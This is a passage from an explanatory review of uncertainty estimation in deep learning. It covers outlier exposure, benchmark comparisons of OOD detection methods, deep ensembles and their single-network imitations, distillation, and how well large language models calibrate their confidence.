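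This explains why, in the experiment by Li and colleagues, such a layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as it was trained on more familiar data. The extra examples make the layer more certain about which weights suit cats and dogs, and that certainty extends, without justification, to a new animal that activates the same features. The layer stays uncertain only along directions in feature space that the training images never used, and feature collapse makes unfamiliar inputs less likely to lie along them.

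Grefsrud and colleagues tested evidential learning, dropout and two kinds of ensemble on synthetic data with known true probabilities. All the methods were reasonably well calibrated, but none consistently became more uncertain away from the training data. They used only three datasets and warn against generalising beyond them.

### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

The methods so far see only familiar data. Outlier exposure adds a second collection of images and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them:

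loss = E_in[−ln p_y(x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ(x′)].

The first average is the ordinary loss on labelled images x with true class y. The second is over outliers x′, and λ sets its weight. With two classes, the loss on an outlier is 0.69 if the network assigns 50% to each class, and 1.52 if it assigns 95% to one. The low-confidence training on noise described earlier works the same way, with noise in place of the outliers.

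Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a varied set of other photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most of the test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs. Compared with standard training, accuracy fell on familiar images, and by over 10 points on images under covariate shift. The network had learned to give uncertain predictions for a wide range of unusual images, including ones it should still classify correctly, such as a distorted photograph of a dog. This training could easily do more harm than good in a system that will encounter bad weather more often than new kinds of object.

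A network with an extra class called "other" can assign an input that is neither a cat nor a dog to that class, instead of dividing its probability between the two. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", then tested it on the remaining classes. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The network had little chance of learning anything general from so few examples of "other", and a broad collection would surely work better.

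### The methods side by side

In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues published a comparison of 23 methods, using a ResNet-50 and ImageNet. They tested selective prediction and OOD detection. In selective prediction, the system rejects the inputs it is most uncertain about, and its score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. OOD detection is scored by AUROC. The near-OOD sets were SSB-hard, whose classes are easily confused with ImageNet's, and NINCO. The far-OOD sets were textures and a collection of plants and animals. All figures are averages over three runs.

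| Method | Selective prediction | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Dropout, 100 runs | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Variational last layer | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
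| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Deep ensemble (ten networks) | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

The plain network is good at rejecting its own errors. Only six of the 23 methods scored higher, and four of those use several networks. DDU is one of the other two, but it uses the ordinary softmax entropy for this test, so its density does not explain its higher score. The selective score depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its ranking, so SNGP's low score may be partly due to lower accuracy.

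On far-OOD images, the plain network did clearly worse than the ensemble. The Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network, did best among the single-network methods in the table and matched the ensemble on both kinds of unfamiliar image. The variational last layer is also Bayesian but did much worse than the plain network, so whether a method is Bayesian predicts little about how well it does. Running dropout a hundred times made almost no difference, although dropout had done very well in the test on darkening streets. Dividing the logits by a temperature helped more than SNGP did. The evidential and posterior networks did badly on all three measures.

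These results contradict a survey from a few months earlier. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes SNGP as matching a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection. Hofman and colleagues started the ImageNet networks from existing weights and trained them for only 20 more epochs (passes through the data), which may be too late to impose a distance constraint. But on CIFAR-10, where they trained from scratch, SNGP still scored below the plain network on both near-OOD images (0.847 against 0.872) and far-OOD images (0.884 against 0.912). SNGP's performance probably depends heavily on settings and implementation.

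DDU's results differ more between the two datasets. On CIFAR-10 it reached 0.899 and 0.935, about level with the ensemble, while on ImageNet its near-OOD score was almost 0.1 below the plain network's. This may be partly because ImageNet has fewer images per class from which to estimate a larger covariance matrix. It has about 1,300 training images per class, and the covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about two million separate entries. CIFAR-10 has nearly four times as many images per class, and its network has a quarter as many features.

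### What the estimates leave out

Jiménez and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond any single method. A prediction can be wrong because of noise in the labels, variance (another training run would have given a different answer) or bias (every training run leads to the same mistake). Variance and bias both come from what the model has not learned, so they belong to epistemic uncertainty, but methods that measure disagreement between plausible models capture only variance.

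Bias is then counted as noise. Suppose the true value at some input is 1, with a noise variance of 0.01, and every plausible network predicts 0 there. Because the predictions are identical, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero. A network that also learns to predict the noise variance will estimate it as 1.01, the squared error of 1 from the bias plus the true variance. The user concludes that the data are too noisy for collecting more to help, when the data have little noise and the error comes mostly from the model. Jiménez and colleagues show this with a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end. The networks smoothed over the oscillations, estimated a lot of noise where there was almost none, and gave similar outputs.

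Their second objection is that the methods also miss part of the variance. Retraining on the same data from a different random initialization shows the effect of the initialization, but not the effect of a different data sample. Different methods capture different parts of the variance, so their estimates are not comparable.

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (June 2026) replied that such estimates can still be trusted locally if they pass a test called epistemic calibration. The test groups inputs for which the model gives the same full distribution of predictions. Within each group, the average prediction must match the observed frequency of the label.

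Suppose the average prediction is a 70% chance of a dog for two equally large groups of photographs. In the first group, all the plausible networks predict 70%. In the second, half predict 50% and half predict 90%. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second are dogs, the model is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because 70% of all the photographs are dogs. It is not epistemically calibrated, because that would require 70% in each group. Hoarau proves that a model meets this requirement exactly when the variance of the predictions in each group equals their average squared distance from the true frequency. In the second group, the variance is 0.04, but the average squared distance from 60% is 0.05.

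The test needs only labelled data and detects failures that ordinary calibration misses, but it doesn't remove the objection about bias. The program that answers "dog, 0.6" for every photograph passes perfectly when 60% of them show dogs, even though it reports no epistemic uncertainty. Hoarau acknowledges this limit and presents the result as complementary to that of Jiménez and colleagues. According to one of the theorems, the spread of an epistemically calibrated model's predictions adds no information about the label once their average is known. A model that passes the test on cats and dogs may also still fail it on aeroplanes.

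### Is OOD detection a fair test?

Most of these methods became known for flagging unfamiliar images. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that success at this task doesn't measure how well a method estimates epistemic uncertainty. Common epistemic scores estimate regret, the amount by which the network's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. The best score for detection, the density ratio described earlier, doesn't depend on the network's errors. For example, a familiar breed that the network keeps getting wrong has high regret, but a good detector shouldn't flag it.

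Selective prediction is a different task from finding what the network has failed to learn. Suppose the network is wrong 42% of the time on a blurred photograph, where even the best predictor would be wrong 40% of the time. On a sharp photograph, the network is wrong 30% of the time and the best predictor 1%. A system built to make few errors should reject the blurred photograph first, but one built to find what the network has failed to learn should pick the sharp one, where the regret (the network's error rate minus the best predictor's) is 29 points instead of 2.

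Paplhám and colleagues measured regret directly on CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about fifty people, treating the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. They compared 14 methods and found that the ranking by regret was largely unlike the ranking by OOD detection, with some methods near the top of one and near the bottom of another. A poor detection score is therefore weak evidence that a method misjudges epistemic uncertainty. It is still good evidence against using the method as a detector, which is what many users want it for. The photographs were all of familiar kinds, so the test doesn't show which method best estimates regret on new kinds of input.

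Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, propose separating the two aims by treating doubt about whether an input belongs to the training domain as a third kind of uncertainty. They tested an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 on a mixture of house numbers and photographs like those in its training set. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but their epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher than that of the familiar photographs. They conclude that a system should model both how common an input is, p(x), and the probability of each label given the input. A density alone can be a poor detector, as the examples with bell curves showed. DDU already comes close to this proposal, but it uses a density of the features in place of p(x). On ImageNet, that density did better than the plain network on textures and plants but much worse on classes closely related to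 the familiar ones.

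## What do ensembles add, and can one network match them?

Many of the methods above try to get from one network what a deep ensemble gets from several. An ensemble helps because separate training runs can produce different networks. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and in every training photograph the ears and the muzzle indicate the same animal. One network may learn to rely mostly on the ears and another on the muzzle, and both will label new cats and dogs correctly. But they will disagree about an animal with a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle, and running only one of them can't detect that disagreement.

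### Training and averaging

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell train every network in an ensemble on the whole training set, but give each one different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They average the networks' probabilities for each new input, and recommend using five networks. Older kinds of ensemble often train each member on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this kind of sampling made their networks worse.

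The members never interact, so they can train at the same time on separate machines. This shortens training but doesn't reduce the extra computation and storage. Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs needs as much computation per prediction as an ensemble of ten, but it stores only one set of weights.

Averaging lowers confidence only where the members disagree. If two members give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for cat and dog, the average is (0.5, 0.5). The entropy split described earlier for dropout gives a total entropy of 0.693, of which 0.325 is the members' average entropy and 0.368 is disagreement. A single network that outputs (0.5, 0.5) has the same total entropy, but its output can't be split into these two parts.

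Averaging also improves the probabilities. If the animal is a cat, the two members have Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41 on average, while the ensemble scores 0.25. The gain of 0.16 equals the variance of the members' probabilities. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the gain always equals this variance, so an ensemble's Brier score is never worse than the average of its members' scores. It can be much worse than the best member's, as it is here.

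### The gain under shift

In the tests by Ovadia and colleagues on distorted photographs, ensembles of ten networks had a far lower ECE than single networks.

| Dataset and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, one network | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

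The ensembles' advantage is largest where calibration is hardest. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had an error of 2.2% at the lower quartile, slightly better than the ensemble, but 18.0% at the upper quartile. The ensembles also had the lowest Brier scores at every quartile on both datasets, so they weren't just less confident about everything.

For advertising clicks, however, the ensemble's ECE was slightly higher than the single network's at all three quartiles (14.1% against 13.5% at the upper quartile), although its Brier score was better.

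Most of the gain came from the first five members, though ensembles kept improving up to 50 members. We would expect this pattern if each member's prediction consisted of a part common to all networks trained this way and an independent random part. Averaging M members leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the random part by M, so five members remove 80% of that variance, ten remove 90% and fifty remove 98%.

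An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many weights as one network, and size alone might explain its advantage. To check, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR networks. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or heavy distortion. This is evidence against size as the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because doubling the filters multiplies most of the weights by only about four, and the control did not include ImageNet.

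### Can a better single network do the same?

Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of any size that perform equally well on familiar data. They plotted performance on familiar photographs against performance on shifted ones for 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks, 78 ImageNet networks, and ensembles of four networks. A single network's performance on familiar photographs largely predicts its performance on shifted ones, and the ensembles followed the same trend for accuracy, log-likelihood and Brier score. An ensemble therefore did better under shift than its members, but no better than a single network that matched it on familiar photographs.

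In one comparison, an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets and a single wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same classes (scores are summed over the classes, not averaged). The two approaches also tended to help on the same images. Their per-image improvements over a single small network had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

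Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted photographs on which the individual ensemble members were equally uncertain, and found that the members disagreed almost as much on one set as on the other. Disagreement was higher on shifted photographs overall because each member was unsure about more of them, whereas the usual explanation is that the training data constrain the members less there. If this held for every kind of input, disagreement would add little to what a single network's uncertainty already shows.

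This result may not hold for every kind of input. All the shifted sets in this study contained familiar classes, in photographs that were newer, collected differently or distorted. The study did not test unfamiliar classes, such as an aeroplane shown to the cat-and-dog network.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The wider networks that Ovadia and colleagues tested were no more accurate under shift, so they were not the equally good single networks that Abe and colleagues describe. Extra width seems to replace an ensemble only when it improves the network. The studies also measure calibration differently. Abe and colleagues found that a single network's ECE on familiar data is a poor predictor of its ECE under shift, so they had no trend to compare ensembles with. They instead used a squared version of calibration error and found that ensembles had no special advantage on it.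 The ensembles in the table above did greatly reduce ECE, but nobody can predict from a single network's ECE on familiar data whether it would match them.

A single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to obtain. Abe and colleagues acknowledge this and still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a given network. The single network also doesn't necessarily use fewer resources. Making every layer four times as wide gives most layers about 16 times as many weights, while an ensemble of four networks has only four times as many.

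### A theorem about very wide models

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a version of the equivalence for random-feature models. Such a model resembles a network whose hidden units stay fixed at random values while only the output weights learn:

h(x) = (1/√D) Σᵢ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x).

Here φ(ωᵢ, x) is the output of the i-th random unit, θᵢ is its learned weight and D is the number of units. With more units than training examples, many choices of weights fit the data perfectly, and training picks the smallest weights that do. Dern and colleagues show that the average prediction of infinitely many such models equals that of a single infinitely wide model at every input, including inputs unlike the training data. With a small penalty on the weights, the difference between the two predictions grows at most in proportion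 to the penalty.

At realistic network sizes, averaging M models divides their variance by M, and giving one model M times as many units reduces its variance by about the same factor. In an experiment on California house prices, ensembles of small neural networks had nearly the same error as single larger networks with the same total number of weights.

The theorem covers models that predict numbers from fixed random features, but real networks learn their features. It also applies less directly to classifiers, because the model's output most naturally corresponds to a logit, while deep ensembles average probabilities. If two members have logit gaps of 5 and 1, their confidences are 99.3% and 73.1%, and the ensemble's is 86.2%. A single network with the average gap of 3 would have a confidence of 95.3%. So a wide network could reproduce the average logits exactly and still be more confident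 than the ensemble.

The proof also shows that disagreement between members of these models, measured as variance, is the expected squared change in a prediction if the model became infinitely wide. Under special assumptions, this variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, a standard measure of uncertainty. For ReLU units, though, Dern and colleagues found that the two variances could differ substantially, and advise caution in safety-critical uses.

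### Why disagreement shrinks in larger networks

If wide networks behave like averages, separately trained wide networks should disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, begins with explicit averaging. He divided 24 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and averaged the predictions within each group. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, disagreement between groups on photographs of house numbers collapsed, and it slowly became a worse way to detect those photographs.

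If the members' probabilities have a variance of 0.16, the averages of independent groups of twelve have a variance of about 0.013. The rest of the disagreement is within the groups, because the total variance is the variance between groups plus the average variance within them. An engineer can recover it by comparing the members of each group, but a wide network has no obvious division into groups.

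Kirsch then trained ensembles of ten small digit classifiers at several widths. Wider members disagreed less on familiar digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, although accuracy hardly changed. Detection of the clothing still improved slightly, which could happen because AUROC depends only on how inputs rank, not on the size of the scores. He notes that another team saw detection get much worse with CIFAR-10. In either case, a disagreement threshold chosen for small networks could fail on large ones.

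His explanation is that a wide network contains something like an ensemble and averages it internally. To test this, he searched the widest digit classifier for ten sub-networks by learning which weights to keep. The selections had to differ, and each sub-network had to classify the training digits well. The sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width, but their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the softmax entropy of the full network.

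Extraction is simpler in large image models, many of which average over a grid of image regions before the final prediction. Kirsch treated the regions as separate members. On ImageNet-V2, rejecting the photographs on which the regions disagreed most left a more accurate set than rejecting those with the highest entropy under the original network, but calibration error was worse. After temperature scaling, the accuracy advantage remained only among the least uncertain photographs. Regions can also disagree simply because they show different things, such as a dog and grass. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising, and says that they don't prove his explanation.

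### Cheaper imitations

BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix W per layer and gives each member i two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ),

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four members need 266,240 numbers, compared with 1,048,576 for four separate matrices. One batched run computes all the members' predictions.

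*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The last two columns of the table are for photographs of house numbers. Disagreement is the quantity from the entropy split.

| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, heavily distorted | AUROC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3.4% | 32.3% | 0.893 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1% | 25.1% | 0.884 | 0.122 |
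| BatchEnsemble | 3.2% | 30.8% | 0.888 | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.7% | 20.6% | 0.924 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble performed almost the same as the single network in every test, and its members hardly disagreed. In a smaller experiment on digits, the members' weights were almost identical too. The original BatchEnsemble study reported better results with larger networks and longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the gain came from the extra capacity, but they haven't tested their own conclusion at that scale.

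A last-layer ensemble shares even more, attaching many output layers, or heads, to one network that computes the features. The heads tend to learn the same function. An earlier remedy forces their weights apart, but heads with different weights can still make nearly the same predictions. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises correlations between the heads' activations. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this raised the variance of the heads' predictions from 0.00005 to 0.0093, compared with 0.0221 for a deep ensemble. ECE fell from 13.5% to 9.0%, still well above the deep ensemble's 3.5%.

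The penalty also improved detection on stronger networks. Compared with the earlier remedy, it raised the AUROC of an 18-layer ResNet trained on half of the CIFAR-10 classes from 0.892 to 0.912 on far-OOD images and from 0.843 to 0.858 on the held-out classes. On a larger network, it did not make the held-out classes easier to detect. A penalty on the heads cannot undo feature collapse in the network they share.

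Perturb-and-Correct creates ensemble members after training (Quint, 2026, *Perturb and Correct*). The method randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer by least squares to keep that layer's outputs nearly the same on a set of training examples. Repeating this with new random changes produces members that agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on others, where the refitted layer no longer cancels the change.

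On CIFAR-10, this imitation matched a deep ensemble of five networks at detecting OOD images. At the usual threshold it accepted 33.1% of near-OOD images and 18.2% of far-OOD ones, compared with 40.4% and 19.5% for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble classified familiar photographs more accurately (96.6% against 95.6%). Training the original network took 8,010 seconds, and building the ensemble from it added at most about 100, whereas training 50 separate networks would have taken about 400,000. The method saves only construction time and storage, because each member must still be run on every input, although members can share any layers before the first change.

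Results on other tasks were more mixed. On ImageNet, Perturb-and-Correct lowered a Vision Transformer's ECE from 9.1% to 5.4% and detected unfamiliar images better than plain confidence did. The Mahalanobis distance, which needs only one run, detected them better still. Quint also applied Perturb-and-Correct to networks that predict the movements of simulated robots. In one set of tests, its AUROC on very unfamiliar movements was at least 0.98 for three robots but 0.343 for a humanoid, where unfamiliar movements tended to produce less uncertainty than familiar ones.

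### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains a single "student" network to reproduce an ensemble's predictions, so only the student has to run afterwards. In the simplest version, the student learns the members' average prediction. It then outputs (0.5, 0.5) both when every member predicts 50% and when their conflicting predictions average to 50%, so the entropy split is lost again.

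*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) trains the student to match the spread of the members' predictions as well as their average. The student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, like the evidential networks described earlier, but it learns how wide to make that distribution from the ensemble's predictions. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet, this student detected unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary network or a student that learned only the average.

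Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, use intervals instead. For each class, the student learns the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. With the two contradictory members above, the interval for "cat" runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Predictions within that interval have entropies from 0.325 to 0.693, so the difference is again 0.368. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and ensembles of five as teachers, the students detected house numbers and distorted photographs about as well as, or better than, the deep ensembles and earlier distillation methods tested.

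So distillation can preserve at least some of an ensemble's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but we can be much less sure that it will for any particular new input. The ensemble runs all its members on that input and measures how much they disagree. The distilled network has to extrapolate the disagreement from the inputs used for distillation, which are usually familiar.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, make this dependence explicit for a method that learns the mean and covariance of the members' outputs. Under smoothness assumptions, the student's error at an input x is at most

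error at the nearest distillation input + C × distance from x to that input,

where C is a constant. The guarantee weakens steadily as inputs become less familiar. They recommend distilling on inputs that resemble the future test data, which is sensible when an engineer knows what those will be.

### Mistakes that all members share

Averaging reduces variance but not bias. Suppose the correct probability of "dog" is 1, and networks trained on the same data predict 0.6 on average, with a variance of 0.04. The expected squared error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 for one network and 0.168 for the average of five, and it approaches 0.16 as more networks are added. In the example of the ears and the muzzle, all ten members may rely on the ears because ears are easier to learn. They would then agree on the wrong answer for an animal with misleading ears.

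Deep ensembles still make many confident errors. In the table by Zamyatin and colleagues, the ensemble had an ECE of 20.6% on heavily distorted photographs, which was the lowest of the four methods but still too high to rely on its confidence. At the usual threshold, it classified 19.9% of the house numbers as in-distribution. In the ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues, a deep ensemble was barely better than a plain network at detecting near-OOD images.

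Abe and colleagues found that ensembles combining different architectures were no more robust than their performance on familiar data would predict. The networks had similar accuracy, and although their different designs might have led them to share fewer mistakes, they had all learned from the same photographs.

In a harder test from genetics, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 new ones. Any answer for a sequence from the new classes was wrong. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were correct.

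## Do language models know when a question is beyond them?

Unlike these classifiers, a language model can reply "I don't know". It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax turns the logits for every token in the vocabulary into probabilities, and the system usually picks the next token at random according to them. Each step is therefore an ordinary classification, but the steps together can produce any text, including "I am 70% sure".

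### What "unfamiliar" can mean

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a question is in-distribution for a large language model, because the training text is vast and developers rarely disclose it. A question can also be unfamiliar in different ways. It may ask about a new fact, such as the result of an election held after the training text was collected. It may come from a new domain, such as chemistry when the developer adjusted the model's confidence using only mathematics questions. It may use a new task format, such as asking for a probability for each option when the model usually picks one. It may also have no knowable answer.

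New facts can even break the assumption behind covariate shift, because the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over time.

Having seen the relevant text doesn't guarantee that a model can answer correctly either. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask for the fifth word of the seventh chapter of a Harry Potter novel. A model trained on the book may still be unable to find a word by its position. For these reasons, researchers mostly test models on hard questions, or on questions unlike those in a smaller dataset that they control.

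### Four sources of confidence

**Token probabilities** are the closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the model's probability is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

The probability a model gives to an answer is the probability of one wording, not the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris", 0.15 to "Paris, France" and 0.05 to "Lyon". The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.5, although 95% of the total is on Paris. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and twenty have 0.12. Researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the probability of a T-token answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*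 (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes. A variant called P(True) avoids both problems by asking the model whether it can answer correctly and using the probability of "Yes".

**Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes when asked how likely it is to be right. It is available even when a commercial service hides the token probabilities, but the model generates it like any other text, and it can depend on the wording of the request.

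A **probe** is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict, from a model's internal activations, whether the model's answer will be right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, sampled 100 answers to each training question, graded them, and trained a linear probe to predict the share that were correct. Ten answers per question worked almost as well. Running the trained probe takes less computation than generating a single token.

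**Agreement** measures confidence as the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer, so seven matching answers out of ten mean a confidence of 0.7. The method resembles an ensemble, but all the samples come from the same weights and differ only through the random choice of tokens. Those choices may not reflect what the model has learned. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o may pick 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10.

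| Source | Needs labels? | Runs per question | Needs access to the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | No | One | Yes |
| Stated confidence | No | One | No |
| Probe | Yes | One, without generating an answer | Yes |
| Agreement | No | Several | No |

Labels can improve the other three as well, by showing how to correct their numbers.

Random sampling also gives confidence two meanings. If a model answers a question correctly on 70 of 100 attempts, its ideal confidence before answering is 0.7. Once it has given a particular answer, the ideal confidence is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Yang and colleagues show that, for a confidence based on the question alone, the expected Brier score against single answers exceeds the score against the success rate, μ, by μ(1 − μ). In this example the excess is 0.21, which no estimate based on the question alone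 can remove.

### Comparing the four

Yang and colleagues compared these methods on three open models, using the success rate over 100 sampled answers as the target. The table gives Brier scores for two models on two sets of factual questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and SimpleQA covers obscure facts. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B answered only 3.1% of the questions correctly and gpt-oss-20b only 3.9%.

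| Source | TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b | SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number from 0 to 1 | 0.287 | 0.264 | 0.311 | 0.301 |
| P(True) | 0.325 | 0.244 | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| Stated confidence | 0.246 | 0.120 | 0.467 | 0.189 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.124 | 0.141 | 0.152 | 0.052 |

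Stated confidence worked fairly well for gpt-oss-20b, but on SimpleQA it was worse than a random number for Qwen3-8B. The probes did best on SimpleQA, but for Qwen3-8B, answering "3.1%" to every question would have done slightly better than the probe, with a Brier score of at most 0.030. The rank correlation between the probe's estimates and the success rates was only 0.03 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.64 on TriviaQA, so the probe had learned that the model rarely answers SimpleQA questions correctly, but not which ones it can answer.

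Agreement among a model's samples can mislead in the same way as agreement among ensemble members that share a mistake. When the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how often it repeats the error. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the Brier score worsened from 0.127 with five samples to 0.141 with twenty.

### When a probe meets new questions

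Yang and colleagues also tested each probe on question sets it was not trained on. The next table gives the Brier scores for gpt-oss-20b. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Probe trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| SimpleQA | 0.569 | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 0.257 | 0.863 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
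| MATH | 0.227 | 0.803 | 0.032 | 0.022 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a domain, especially in mathematics, but not consistently across domains. Transfer across domains can fail badly. Probes trained on mathematics score above 0.8 on SimpleQA, where lower scores are better. The TriviaQA probe did well on mathematics for this model but badly for Qwen3-8B, scoring 0.241 on GSM8K compared with 0.038 for a probe trained on GSM8K.

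Difficulty seems to matter as much as subject. TriviaQA and SimpleQA both contain factual questions, but the SimpleQA probe had a Brier score of 0.569 on TriviaQA, far worse than answering with a random number would give. The probe may have carried over the low success rate of its training questions. The model was right on 95.8% of GSM8K, so always answering "3.9%" would give a Brier score of at least 0.84 there, close to the SimpleQA probe's 0.853.

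For gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on a mixture of TriviaQA and GSM8K worked on both datasets and scored 0.071 on SimpleQA. For Qwen3-8B, training the probe on the same mixture doubled its error on MATH compared with training on GSM8K alone.

### Confidence responds too little to difficulty

Stated confidence is usually the only measure of confidence available from commercial models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested it in eleven models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

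This gap of 9 points depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where they were right 58.6% of the time. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It can arise whenever confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, because confidence then changes less than accuracy does.

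Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of a question. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, predicts their age at death, and estimates the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability. On the hardest version, a one-year margin, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%.

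Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated than chat models. Across all margins, their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of success was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for chat models. Michael and colleagues also measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, expressed as a slope. A slope of 1 would mean that confidence did not change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 that it adjusted fully. The average slope was 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with the margin.

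These results cover difficult questions rather than unfamiliar ones. Life expectancy is well documented, and a model can work out that a margin of one year makes a question harder than a margin of twenty. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Questions with no knowable answer

ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, includes questions that a model should recognise as unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions were written by hand so that models could not have trained on them. They are split equally among spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, finding words in well-known texts, and unknowable facts.

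Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated the probability that they were right. With four options, guessing at random and stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Five models did worse. The best were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both at 0.103, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

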